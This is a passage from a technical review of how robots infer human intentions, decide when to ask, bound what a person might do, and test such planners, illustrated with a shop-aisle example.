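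Ghose and colleagues tested both tasks without recruited participants. They simulated the people, except in the tests on real robots, where one of the researchers played the person. When a real robot arm helped prepare two meals, the new method needed one extra step for one meal and three for the other, while the alternatives needed between seven and ten. In hide-and-seek with real robots, a researcher drove the hider along six routes, five times each. The seeking robot took 27 steps on average to catch the hider with the new method, compared with about 51 when it chased the hider and 66 when it wandered.

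These results show that steering can work when people behave as the policy bank predicts. The method assumes that people make no mistakes, keep the same goal and take turns with the robot. The cook also can't wait or repeat an action. A shopper can make mistakes, change goals, wait or repeat an action, and moves at the same time as the robot.

Mistakes matter especially here because steering makes the robot rely heavily on a single action by the person. In the aisle, 12% of shoppers who want shelf A would go right to get round a robot in the middle, and after that one step the robot would give shelf B a probability of 88%. A robot that probes should therefore allow for errors in its model and confirm the result before it does anything hard to undo.

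### Asking only when the answer matters

A robot that asks whenever it is unsure of the intention will ask many pointless questions, because different intentions often call for the same action. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, avoid these questions by checking the robot's possible actions first:

1. A prediction model gives each candidate intention a score, and the scores add up to 1.
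2. The robot keeps the intentions whose scores reach a threshold.
3. It finds the best action for each remaining intention and merges those that call for the same action.
4. If one action remains, the robot takes it. If several remain, it asks the person what they want and acts on the answer. If none remains, it stops and the task counts as a failure.

Suppose a robot has to put a carrot in one of three bins. It needs to ask if another bin might be for orange things, but not whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", because the carrot would go in the same place either way. In the aisle, after the first left step, the scores are 0.872 for shelf A and 0.128 for shelf B. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot keeps both shelves as candidates, and it asks because they call for different actions. With a threshold of 0.15, it keeps only A and passes on the right.

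To choose the threshold, Lidard and colleagues used 400 example scenarios for each task, each labeled with the person's true intention. They tried 2,000 thresholds and five settings of the temperature, which controls how extreme the model's scores are. For each combination, they counted how often the correct action was missing from the robot's set.

They then kept only the combinations that passed a statistical test. With a limit of 15%, for example, a combination must miss clearly fewer than 60 times in 400 scenarios, because with 60 misses the true rate could easily be above 15%. The team can also limit how often the robot asks, although sometimes no combination meets both limits.

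This guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the correct action will be missing in no more than the chosen share of new scenarios. In tasks with several steps, a scenario counts as a miss if the correct action is missing at any step. The chosen share was 15% for the two simulated tasks and 25% for the two sorting tasks with real robot arms.

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400 examples. It doesn't cover intentions missing from the list, people who can't give a useful answer, or failures in carrying out the chosen action. In the two-armed sorting task, 75% of the plans were correct, but only 67% of 30 attempts to carry them out succeeded.

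The table compares the method with KnowNo, an earlier method that also sets its threshold from examples but leaves the model's temperature fixed. "Asked" is the share of plans for which the robot requested help.

| Task | Risk-calibrated: asked | Risk-calibrated: correct plans | KnowNo: asked | KnowNo: correct plans | Correct plans without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars in narrow hallways | 27% | 86% | 58% | 87% | 59% |
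| Moving around a person at home | 0% | 86% | 58% | 88% | 61% |
| Sorting objects into three bins | 87% | 76% | 98% | 75% | 58% |
| Two-armed sorting | 85% | 75% | 93% | 75% | 40% |

The hallway result is the most encouraging because the robot asked fewer than half as many questions with almost the same success. The 0% in the home task is hard to reconcile with the last column. A robot that asks nothing can rely only on its own predictions, yet this one did much better than the version that never asks.

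In both sorting tasks, the robot asked almost every time and still chose wrongly in about a quarter of plans. It did better in the two-armed task with a simpler rule, which was to ask whenever the scores were spread out. Under that rule it asked in 88% of plans and got 94% right, though the rule provides no guarantee.

Better predictions reduce the need for questions. In the hallways, a better-trained model cut the share of plans with a question from 27% to 4%, and the robot succeeded about as often. The sorting tasks used GPT-4V, an older vision-language model. Robots using newer models would still have reason to ask, since the best model in the 2026 household tests by Liu and colleagues missed the person's whole goal in more than a third of trials.

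Calibration doesn't replace estimating the value of information, because its guarantee counts every missing action equally, whether the mistake would put a toy in the wrong bin or move the robot into someone's path. A designer should set a stricter limit where mistakes would do more harm, or calibrate against a measure of harm.

### Burdens, surprises and manipulation

Probing gives the robot information but can burden the person. When the robot moves into the middle of the aisle, it lowers its own expected cost by 0.63 but raises the shopper's by 1, because nearly every shopper has to step aside. The robot would make this move if it counted only its own cost, but not if it gave the shopper's cost equal weight. Hu and Fisac minimise the robot's own cost and suggest that later work could add altruism. A shop robot should include the shopper's cost from the start.

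Probing can also frighten people. The ten drivers who supplied data for Chen and colleagues in 2018 said they felt unsafe when the other car changed lanes very close to them. An experimenter was driving that car, and no participant drove with the finished planner, so the complaint is about the manoeuvre.

The objection about manipulation is harder to settle with a cost function. The hide-and-seek robot deliberately makes its opponent flee, which is fair in a game but would be unacceptable in a shop. The cooking robot is easier to defend because fetching water helps with many of the meals, but the cook doesn't know that the robot is leaving them the steps that reveal which meal they are making. A useful test is whether the person would object if they knew why the robot had chosen the action.

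One reply is to limit probing, which guided exploration does by reducing the reward for unfamiliar moves. A safety filter can also block a dangerous probe, and *SHARP* describes a planner that takes the filter's future interventions into account, which should make the planner less likely to choose such a probe. Its tests used simulated driving with recorded human paths, so the people couldn't react to being probed.

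The closest evidence from participants is the table-carrying experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, in which people put slightly more trust in a robot that tested their willingness to adapt than in one that always insisted. The experiment took place online, so it doesn't measure how people feel when a robot moves towards them.

The robot could also make its purpose visible, for example with a light or a short message that it is waiting to see which way the person will go. This addresses the objection that probing is secretive, but it may change the behaviour that the robot is trying to observe. None of the studies of probing by Hu and Fisac, Chen and colleagues, or Ghose and colleagues tested such a signal with participants.

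Asking is more open than probing, but it interrupts people. Ghose and colleagues point out that speech may be impractical when someone is in a conversation, and that some disabilities make it hard to state a goal. Even a clear answer such as "oatmeal" leaves out the toppings and the order of the steps, so the robot may need to ask several more questions. Lidard and colleagues measured how often their robots asked and how often they succeeded, but not how burdensome people found the questions.

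Watching from a distance is the best default for a shop robot because it requires nothing of the shopper. If the shopper is close, there may be no time to talk, and the robot should give way. A short question such as "Left or right?" makes sense when the shopper has stopped, or when the robot is about to fetch something and a mistake would waste the shopper's time. Probing by movement is hardest to justify with strangers, and designers should limit it to moves that are useful anyway and easy to reverse, such as slowing down early or drifting to one side while there is plenty of room.

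## Setting safety limits on what the person might do

Most of the planners so far weigh the risk of a collision against the time a bolder move would save. With a safety limit, the designer instead specifies which actions the person might take, and the robot rules out any move that could lead to a collision while the person stays within that set. The robot's behavior then depends heavily on how wide the designer makes this set. Many methods use the robot's belief about the person to narrow it so that the robot doesn't freeze.

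### From a belief to a no-go area

The basic method has four steps:

1. Keep each candidate intention whose probability reaches a threshold, and set the others aside.
2. Take the bounded action set of each remaining candidate and join these sets together.
3. Compute the reachable set, which here means every position the person could reach at each future moment using only actions in the joined set.
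4. Reject any robot path that comes too close to one of these positions at the same moment.

After the person's first left step in the aisle, the belief is 0.872 for shelf A and 0.128 for shelf B, so a threshold of 0.2 drops B. Suppose the designer's action set contains every move with probability at least 0.1 when β = 2. For A, those moves are left and straight. Two steps later, the person could be anywhere from their current position to two places further left, so the robot can pass on the right.

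A threshold of 0.1 would keep B, whose set contains right and straight. The joined set would then contain all three moves, so the robot would have to wait.

Passing on the right is riskier than it looks. Under the full belief, which includes shelf B and the possibility that β is only 0.5, the person has a 13.7% chance of stepping right next. Half of this comes from the possibility that the person wants B, which the threshold of 0.2 removed. The other half comes from the possibility that the person wants A but steps right anyway, which the limit on moves removed. Each cut-off seems reasonable on its own, but together they leave a 17.6% chance that the person will end up outside the reachable set over the next two steps.

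### The inference hypothesis

Such cut-offs rely on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, the assumption that the person's next action always fits at least one candidate that the robot still considers likely enough. In the aisle, a step to the right violates this assumption, because B is below the threshold and A's set doesn't include that move.

The hypothesis is about actions, so it can still hold when the robot guesses the wrong intention. If the robot guesses A, a person who wants B but walks straight still stays within the set of actions allowed for A. A person who does want A leaves that set by stepping to the right to avoid a trolley.

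A dropped candidate can come back. If the person steps right, the belief in B rises to 0.5 and B's actions rejoin the set at once, but by then the person has already taken a step towards the gap that the robot is using.

Lowering the threshold makes the hypothesis safer, and at zero the robot guards against every candidate regardless of its belief. Hu and colleagues suggest measuring how reliable the robot's inference is on a large dataset and choosing the threshold accordingly. In a shop, the designer could replay recorded walks and count how often someone took a step that was not in the set the robot would have used.

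The threshold also has to suit the number of candidates. Ten equally likely candidates have a probability of 0.1 each, so a threshold of 0.2 would drop them all. A designer can avoid this by adding candidates to the set, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities total at least, say, 0.95. In the aisle, that rule would keep both shelves after the first left step.

### Reachable sets that include the belief

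In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) apply the cut-off to the person's moves instead of to the candidates. They keep every move that is probable enough under the robot's whole belief. With a cut-off of 10%, they still keep a step to the right after the person's first step to the left, because its probability is 13.7%.

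The set changes with every step the person might take. If they go left again, the probability of a right step falls to 7.4% and the right step drops out of the set. If they go straight, that probability rises to 19.4%. The software therefore has to track the person's position and the robot's belief together.

It does this with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that works in continuous time and space. The software gives every combination of position and belief a number, which is zero or less if the person could bring about that combination by a certain time and positive otherwise. At the start, only the present combination and a tiny area around it have a number of zero or less. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation describes how the boundary of this area moves outwards, assuming that at each point the person takes whichever permitted action pushes the boundary furthest. Finally,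 the software discards the beliefs and keeps the positions.

All permitted moves count equally, however likely they are. This makes the forecast less precise, but also less sensitive to a wrong starting belief or a missing goal. In the team's example, the robot's model included two goals, but the person walked straight between them to a third. An ordinary probabilistic forecast gave too little weight to the space straight ahead, and the simulated robot collided with the person. The reachable set included that space even with a cut-off of 0.2, so the robot avoided the person.

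Bansal and colleagues also demonstrated the behaviour on a small wheeled robot with a human participant, whom they tracked with motion capture. They did too few runs to estimate a collision rate.

The guarantee requires that every action that reaches the cut-off under the person's true intention also reaches it under the robot's current belief. The reachable set then contains every position the person can get to through such actions. After one left step, the condition holds for someone who wants B and has a β of 2, because both of their likely moves, right and straight, are still in the set. After two left steps, it fails because a right step now has a probability of only 7.4% under the belief. A shopper who takes two steps left to get round a trolley and then turns right for B can therefore walk out of the set.

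The same method can estimate how long the robot might need to learn what sort of person it is dealing with. In one example, the person either walked straight ahead with small variations or moved at random, and the robot began 90% sure that they were moving at random. If they were actually walking straight, the robot would need between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of it. The slowest case was someone who kept walking 15 degrees off the straight line, the least informative direction the model allowed. A cautious robot would guard against both possibilities for the full 11.2 seconds, which is longer than most encounters in an aisle.

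Computing these sets becomes much harder as the list of goals grows. With two goals, the belief adds one dimension to the person's two coordinates, and each further goal adds another. Methods that divide the space into a grid can handle about six or seven dimensions in practice.

### Updating the set as confidence changes

The robot also needs a new reachable set whenever its confidence in the model changes, and computing one from scratch is usually too slow. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* solved this in 2022 by computing a family of sets in advance.

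The example is a robot car that uses a neural network to predict another driver's steering and acceleration. The prediction is a bell curve for each. The robot then does the following:

1. It compares the driver's last action with the prediction and updates β, which ranges here from a low value up to 1.
2. It divides the spread (variance) of each bell curve by β, so low confidence makes the curve wider.
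3. It cuts off the tails to get a lowest and a highest value for steering and for acceleration.
4. It looks up the set of all states that the other car could reach in the next three seconds with values in that range.

A second neural network, trained beforehand, computes the answer in the last step. It takes the edges of the range as inputs, so the same network works for any level of confidence. Checking for a possible collision took 0.0037 seconds on average.

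The test used two recorded scenes in which the first network predicted badly. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the right-hand lane as the robot car approached at 21 metres per second. With the updated set, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time. Without it, the car detected the danger only 10 metres before the line, braked as hard as it could and still hit the other car. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign. The distances were 48 metres with the updated set and 6 metres without it, and the outcomes were the same as in the first scene.

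These differences are striking, but the lowest value of β was tuned by hand on the same two scenes. The cut-off was also severe, keeping only the central 7.5% of each predicted bell curve at full confidence and about 41% of the original curve at the lowest confidence. The reachable set is wider than these figures suggest because it includes cases where the driver holds an extreme value for the full three seconds.

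At best, the set contains everything a driver can do within the current range. A driver who behaves predictably and then swerves can go outside that range, as can happen with Tian and colleagues' filter. The stored sets are also a neural network's approximations, so they could leave out a position the driver can reach.

### Planning for what the robot will learn

A robot that avoids a person's reachable set doesn't account for its own ability to react. It treats any path the person could reach as unsafe, even if it would have time to turn away. Hu and colleagues instead ask whether the robot can stay safe by responding to each step the person takes.

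They also account for changes in the belief, which can make a plan either more or less cautious. In the aisle, with a threshold of 0.2, suppose the person goes straight twice after their first left step. Both steps are in A's set, so they don't break the inference hypothesis. But they raise the belief in B from 0.128 to 0.187 and then to 0.230, which is above the threshold, so B counts again. The person may then step right without breaking the hypothesis. A planner that assumes B will stay dropped will treat the right-hand side as safe throughout.

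The *Deception Game* planner foresees this by treating the encounter as a game against an imagined opponent. The opponent tries to cause a failure, but may only take actions that the inference hypothesis permits. The planner gives each combination of physical state and belief a safety value:

safety value now = the smaller of (a) the safety margin now and (b) the best safety value the robot can secure for the next moment, whatever permitted action the person takes

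The margin is negative when the car collides or leaves the road, so a safety value of zero or more means the robot can avoid failure from here on. The full version also requires the robot to reach its destination. The permitted actions in (b) depend on the belief, and the next belief depends on the action, so the opponent can gain by acting ambiguously.

In one simulated run, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider to keep the car from identifying which they were. The car turned left, which led the person to move in a direction that the Segway model ruled out. This showed that the person was a pedestrian, who could not come back quickly enough to block the car, so the car turned right and passed in front.

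The team's small road-crossing test included a contingency planner. It dropped any type whose probability fell below the threshold and guarded against the rest, but did not plan for a dropped type to return. In a second set of trials, the simulated person broke the inference hypothesis. The planners used a threshold of 0.2, but the person could take actions that fitted only a type with a probability as low as 0.05.

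| Planner | Failures when the hypothesis held | Average time | Failures when the person broke it | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likeliest type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Guard against both types | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the person violated the hypothesis, the Deception Game planner was still fast but hardly safer than the contingency planner, with four fewer failures in 1,000 trials. Only the robot that never relied on its belief had no failures.

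The robot is guaranteed to reach its destination without a collision if it starts with a safety value of zero or more and the inference hypothesis holds at every step. This guarantee requires an exact solution, which the team could compute to high accuracy only for this small problem. For the larger crossing with nine possible destinations, they trained the planner by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through simulated trial and error. This produces an approximate solution, so the guarantee does not apply.

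The larger test included people whose movements were themselves trained to cause a failure. "Unfinished" again includes both failures and timeouts.

| Planner | Adversary kept to the hypothesis: failed | Unfinished | Adversary broke the hypothesis: failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likeliest candidate | 40.7% | 40.7% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Contingency | 31.2% | 39.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
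| Guard against everything | 22.3% | 84.6% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Deception Game | 5.7% | 5.9% | 36.4% | 36.4% |

Shoppers rarely try to collide with a robot, and the Deception Game planner failed in only 0.5% of runs when the simulated people walked to a goal with some random disturbance. Still, the rise in its failure rate from 5.7% to 36.4% shows most clearly how much its safety depends on the inference hypothesis. The worst-case planner was safer against the rule-breaking adversary mainly because it rarely made progress.

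Hu and colleagues also connected the method to a neural network that predicts traffic by producing 64 possible paths. They tested this version at a single intersection. The test shows that the method can run with a modern predictor but provides little evidence of how safe the combination is.

### Certifying a filter that relies on the belief

A safety filter can use the same safety value to check another planner's actions. If the planned action keeps the value above a chosen level, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the filter substitutes the safest known action. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) calls this a belief-space safety filter and develops a way to certify neural-network approximations of it.

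In the larger road crossing, 94.3% of 1,000 trials against a trained adversary were safe with the belief-space filter, compared with 77.7% with a filter that ignored the belief. These figures exactly match the 5.7% and 22.3% failure rates from 2023 in the table above, so they are probably the same result and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

The new part is the certificate. Hu computes it like this:

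1. Draw 20,000 random starting situations that the filter considers safe.
2. Simulate each for ten seconds, with the filter running and the adversary attacking.
3. Count the failures.
4. Find a failure rate so high that, if it were the true one, so few failures would occur by luck at most once in 100,000 such tests.

Of the 20,000 runs, 438 (2.19%) failed. Allowing for chance, this certifies that at least 97.34% of such encounters are safe. The robot's inference was wrong in 475 runs, meaning that the adversary did something outside the permitted set, and 338 of those runs (71%) failed. Only 100 of the other 19,525 runs (0.5%) failed.

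Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the inference would hold for the whole ten seconds. In a test, it rejected 4.67% of starting situations. In another 20,000 runs drawn only from situations it accepted, failures fell to 107 and the certified level rose to 99.21%. The inference was still wrong in 101 of those failures.

The higher figure doesn't cover the rejected situations, where the robot has to hand control to a person or switch to a more cautious filter. This is a sensible trade, because the alternative is to make the filter stricter everywhere. Without the classifier, raising the required safety value from 0.1 to 0.7 brought the certified level to only 98.7%, and matching the classifier's level this way made the robot reject many more starting situations.

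These results all come from simulations against one fixed adversarial policy. The certificate covers encounters drawn in the same way with the same opponent, and it assumes that the filter's actions don't change how encounters unfold. Hu expects a less aggressive opponent to cause no more failures, which is plausible but unproven. A different opponent could cause more. A person with no hostile intent could also invalidate the certificate by moving in a way that the simulated adversary never did and that the robot's inference handles badly.

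A certified level of 99.21% still permits a failure in about one encounter in 127. Certifying the failure rate of 1 in 100 million that Cheng and colleagues argued for would take more than a billion simulated encounters without a failure, and the result would still apply only to the simulated opponent.

### A margin set from past errors

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) combines two tools to measure how wrong the robot's predictions have been and keep extra distance to make up for the error. The method doesn't rule out anything the person might do.

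A control barrier function measures how safe the present state is and limits how fast that measure may fall. Here the measure is the squared distance between the robot and the person, minus the square of a 1-metre safety radius. In the simplest form of the rule, the measure may fall each second by no more than its present value. If the robot and the person are 2 metres apart, the measure is 4 − 1 = 3. At that distance it falls at 4 times their closing speed, so they may approach each other at no more than 0.75 metres per second, and this limit drops as they get closer.

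The closing speed depends on what the person does, which the robot can only predict, so the robot subtracts a margin from the rate at which the measure may fall. With a margin of 1, the measure may fall by only 2 per second, and the permitted closing speed drops to 0.5 metres per second.

The robot sets the margin using conformal risk control, which belongs to the same family of statistical methods that Lidard and colleagues used to decide when a robot should ask. From past errors in its predicted safety condition, it picks the smallest margin that keeps the average overshoot, the amount by which errors exceed the margin, below a target. Suppose the past errors were 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. With a margin of 0.6, only the last error exceeds it, by 0.4, so the average overshoot is 0.1. Reducing the average to 0.01 requires a margin of 0.96. The real calculation also gives recent errors more weight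 and corrects for the limited amount of data.

A small average overshoot doesn't by itself mean that large errors are rare. The proof therefore adds an allowance to the margin and uses a standard inequality:

chance that the error exceeds the margin plus the allowance ≤ average overshoot ÷ allowance

For an average overshoot of 0.01 and a chance of 1%, the allowance is 1, which is larger than the margin in the example. It is this large because the calculation assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed.

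The guarantee is that if the robot is safe now, it will still be safe at the next time step, 0.1 seconds later, with at least the chosen probability. Even if that probability is 99%, this is much weaker than being 99% safe over a whole encounter. An eight-second encounter has 80 time steps, and a 1% risk at each would give a 55% chance of at least one violation if the errors were independent. A violation means coming within the safety radius, and the robot may recover from it without a collision.

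In the tests, a small neural network adjusted the margin to the situation. In one scenario, a robot met one person head-on 100 times, and the person passed at random on the left or right. In each of five others, the robot crossed a simulated crowd 100 times, with the crowd's movements generated by a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians.

| Method | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: safety violations | Crowd: reached goal | One person: collisions | One person: reached goal |
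|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
| Adjustable margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |

Adjusting the margin works better than keeping it fixed, because the robot can be cautious around someone unpredictable without being cautious everywhere. But a 3% collision rate is far too high for a shop, and Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot didn't reach its 99% target. They attribute the shortfall to the network's imperfect estimates of the margin.

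The guarantee can fail when a person behaves differently from the people in the data. That could easily happen near the robot, since the recordings were of pedestrians with no robots around. For example, someone who steps in front of the robot to see what it does will produce errors that the margin was not designed to cover.

### Preparing for the worst path near the prediction

Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, begin with a single predicted path for the person and guard against the worst path within a certain distance of it. The robot looks for the plan whose highest possible cost is lowest:

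1. It simplifies the problem so that a formula can supply a first plan for the robot and a worst response by the person.
2. It makes random changes to the person's path. It keeps those that raise the robot's cost, and occasionally others, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
3. It makes random changes to its own plan and keeps mostly those that lower the cost.
4. It repeats the second and third steps many times, makes its first move and searches again.

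The designer limits how far the imagined actions may stray from the predicted ones by requiring the squared differences between them to add up to no more than a chosen bound. In the aisle, suppose left, straight and right have the values −1, 0 and 1, and the robot predicts two left steps. A bound of 1 allows one of them to become a straight step. A bound of 4 also allows one to become a right step. A bound of 8 allows both to become right steps, and therefore allows every possible pair of moves.

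A single bound around one prediction therefore works poorly for a person with several candidate intentions. A small bound leaves out shelf B, while one large enough to include the path to B also includes everything between that path and the predicted one. A designer could instead run the search once for each likely candidate, with a small bound each time, but this would take more computation.

In simulations with one to ten people, a wider bound kept the robot further from them and made its paths longer, but reduced collisions when people strayed from the prediction. In a simulated driving task, the method found lower-cost plans in less time than two approximations from earlier work, while an exact solution took more than an hour.

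The plan is guaranteed to approach the one with the best worst case only as the number of random changes grows without limit, so a robot that has to move now may stop before finding either that plan or the person's most dangerous response. The method also minimises a cost function in which closeness to the person is only one part, so it doesn't strictly rule out a collision. A person can also go outside the bound, for instance just by turning round. Christie and Losey present the bound as a way to keep the robot from considering unrealistic behaviour, which is useful, but the designer has to know which behaviour is unrealistic.

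### A limit that does not depend on the intention

A shop robot works best if it uses the belief to plan well ahead and a limit based on physical movement when it is close to the person. Hu similarly recommends that, whenever the robot's inference looks unreliable, it fall back on a filter that ignores the belief.

Suppose the robot moves at 0.8 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It takes 0.8 seconds and 0.32 metres to stop, while a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.12 metres. The robot will stop before they meet, whichever shelf the person wants, if it starts braking when the gap is 1.44 metres plus some room for its reaction time and the size of both bodies. At half the speed, the 1.44 metres falls to 0.64, so slowing down lets the robot pass closer without relying on its belief about which shelf the person wants.

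Further away, the robot can safely use thresholds such as 0.2, because a mistake there should only make it stop and lose a few seconds. The close-range limit assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.4 metres per second. A running child moves faster than that, and even a stopped robot can be in the way of someone walking backwards.

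## Testing the planner with simulated and real people

If a robot stops in an aisle for no visible reason, the fault could be in its belief, its forecast or its choice of action. An assessor should therefore test the belief first, then the forecast, then the whole robot. The first two tests need only recordings of people walking, so nobody has to stand in front of a moving robot until the third.

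### Testing the belief

A belief is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. In walks where the robot gives a shelf an 80% probability, the person should go to that shelf about 80% of the time.

To check this, the assessor replays recorded walks, notes the robot's belief in the likelier shelf at a fixed moment, such as after the second step, and groups the walks by that belief. Each walk should count only once, because repeated updates from one shopper are not independent tests. The walks should also come from people whose data the designer did not use to set β. The figures below are invented and cover 500 walks.

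| Belief in the likelier shelf | Walks | Average belief | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 58% |
| 70–90% | 150 | 80% | 70% |
| 90–100% | 250 | 96% | 84% |

The gap of 2 points in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the gaps of 10 and 12 points are too large to be due to chance. The average gap, weighted by the number of walks, is 9.4 points.

This robot is overconfident, which leads it to pass when it should wait. At a belief of 96%, it calculates an expected cost of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.76 for passing. Since it is right only 84% of the time, the actual average cost is 4.04, slightly worse than waiting. A lower β or a larger share of random actions in the model would reduce the overconfidence.

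The robot's belief should be informative as well as calibrated. If half of all shoppers go to each shelf, a robot that always gives both shelves 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its belief doesn't help predict where a particular shopper will go. The log-loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the robot gave to the true intention, also measures how informative the belief is. Always answering 50% scores 0.69. A belief of 80% in the correct shelf scores 0.22, while a belief of 1% scores 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

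The assessor should also measure how early the robot recognises the person's intention. A practical definition of recognition is the moment after which the robot's belief in the true intention stays above 80%. If the robot has to choose a side two seconds before it meets the person, recognising the intention one second before is too late, even if the belief is accurate by then.

Some intentions are hard for anyone to recognise. Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, had 12 people watch a robot arm replay 30 movements that an expert had steered with a joystick. The participants named the object they thought the arm was heading for, and could change their answer or say they weren't sure. In eight of the movements, the expert had switched to another object midway. A similar test with recorded walks would provide a useful human baseline for the robot's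 accuracy.

### Testing the forecast

Researchers usually measure a forecast's accuracy by displacement error, the distance between the person's predicted and actual positions. They either average this error over the whole forecast or measure it only at the final moment. When a forecast contains several paths, they often score only the one closest to the path the person took.

These measures can hide serious errors. Suppose shelves A and B are 4 metres apart and half the shoppers go to each. A forecast that everyone will walk down the middle is always 2 metres off at the end of the path. A forecast that everyone will go to shelf A is correct half the time and 4 metres off the other half, so its average error is also 2 metres. But it would send the robot into the path of shoppers heading for B. A forecast that contains both paths has an error of zero on the closest-path measure, even if it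 gives the true path a probability of only 1%.

An occupancy forecast therefore needs a calibration test too. If the robot predicts with 95% probability that the person will be in a certain region two seconds from now, the person should be there in about 95 of 100 walks. The assessor should also report the size of the region, since a region that covers the whole aisle would always pass.

These are open-loop tests, meaning the software compares forecasts with a recording and no robot acts on them. In a closed-loop test, the robot acts on each forecast, and its actions affect what happens next.

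A better open-loop score doesn't reliably make a vehicle safer. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, combined seven forecasting methods with two planners for a simulated car. One planner used only each road user's most probable path, while the other made a contingency plan. They also gave both planners the recorded future as a perfect forecast. They tested each combination in 50 difficult scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. The table shows some of the results. Wayformer, MTR and Autobot are neural networks, and "Mini" means a smaller version.

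| Forecast | Average error of the closest of six paths | Collisions: most probable path | Collisions: contingency plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded future | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 m | 14% | 4% |
| Simple extrapolation | 1.52 m | 18% | 4% |

With 50 scenes, each collision is 2 percentage points, so the difference between MTR and MTR-Mini with the contingency planner is only four crashes against one, which could be chance. The evidence that the planner matters is stronger, because the contingency planner had fewer collisions than the other planner with every forecast, though it drove a little more slowly. The other planner crashed in six scenes even with a perfect forecast of what everyone would do.

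Wayformer's error was 0.57 metres over the whole dataset but 0.87 metres in the difficult scenes, so an average over mostly ordinary encounters can hide how much worse a forecast is in difficult ones. Bouzidi and colleagues also measured how much the end of a forecast path jumped from one update to the next. The Autobot networks were much less stable than the others, and the planner that followed a single path got its lowest overall scores with them, probably because it had to keep changing its plan. The recorded traffic didn't react to the car, so the study doesn't show how these forecasts would perform around people who do.

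*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for a car's own plans rather than its forecasts of others. Plans from runs that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed runs. Adjusting the plans by a few centimetres raised one model's closed-loop score by 9.5 points, even though it moved them slightly further from the human path.

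*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports a small benefit from open-loop scores. Software trained to score plans only by open-loop quality raised the success rate in 280 simulated scenarios from 29.40% to 31.07%. In a second simulator, the car made more progress and left the road less often, but collisions increased slightly. Open-loop tests are therefore an easy way to reject a poor forecast, but they can't show that a robot is safe.

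### Measuring the whole encounter

The assessor should define each measure before the trials start, because it is easy to choose a flattering definition afterwards.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Collision | Any contact between the robot and a person, with a note of whether the robot was moving |
| Near miss | An encounter without contact in which the time to collision falls below a set limit, such as one second |
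| Delay | The extra time a trip takes compared with the same trip through an empty aisle, measured for the robot and for the person |
| Needless stop | A stop that the planner would not have made if it had known the person's true intention |
| Questions asked | The number per encounter, and the share whose answer changed what the robot did |
| Comfort and trust | Ratings that people give straight after the encounter, together with how often they step aside or avoid the robot |

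The time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it closes. If a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second approach each other head-on, a gap of 1.5 metres closes in 0.68 seconds. The assessor can count needless stops by rerunning each encounter in simulation, giving the planner the person's true intention, and seeing which stops disappear.

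Reporting these measures separately is better than combining them in one score. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through motorway roadworks, the overall scores of two planners differed by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. One covered more of the route by driving more aggressively, while the other broke fewer rules. The benchmark's open-loop test could not reveal this difference, because the recording determines how far the car gets.

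*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also reports collision rate and position error separately rather than as a combined score. It gives both at a series of moments up to six seconds ahead, so a reader can see when a model starts to drift.

Showing that a planner rarely causes collisions takes many trials. After 300 independent encounters with no collision, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the true collision rate is below about 1% per encounter. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 collision-free encounters. Near misses are more common than collisions, so recording them can reveal a problem sooner.

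### Simulated people who fit the model too well

Few teams can stage thousands of encounters with real people, so most testing takes place in simulation. If the simulated people follow the same noisy-rational model that the robot uses to interpret them, the robot's assumptions about human error are correct by construction, and its results will look better than they would with real people.

Suppose the robot assumes β = 2 and starts with equal belief in both shelves. After one left step, its belief in shelf A is 98%. If the simulated people also have β = 2, 98% of those who step left are heading for shelf A, and the robot appears perfectly calibrated. If real shoppers have β = 0.5, only 73% of those who step left are heading there. The real average cost of passing on the right is then 6.1 instead of the 1.3 the robot predicts, and testing with more simulated people at β = 2 would not reveal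 the error.

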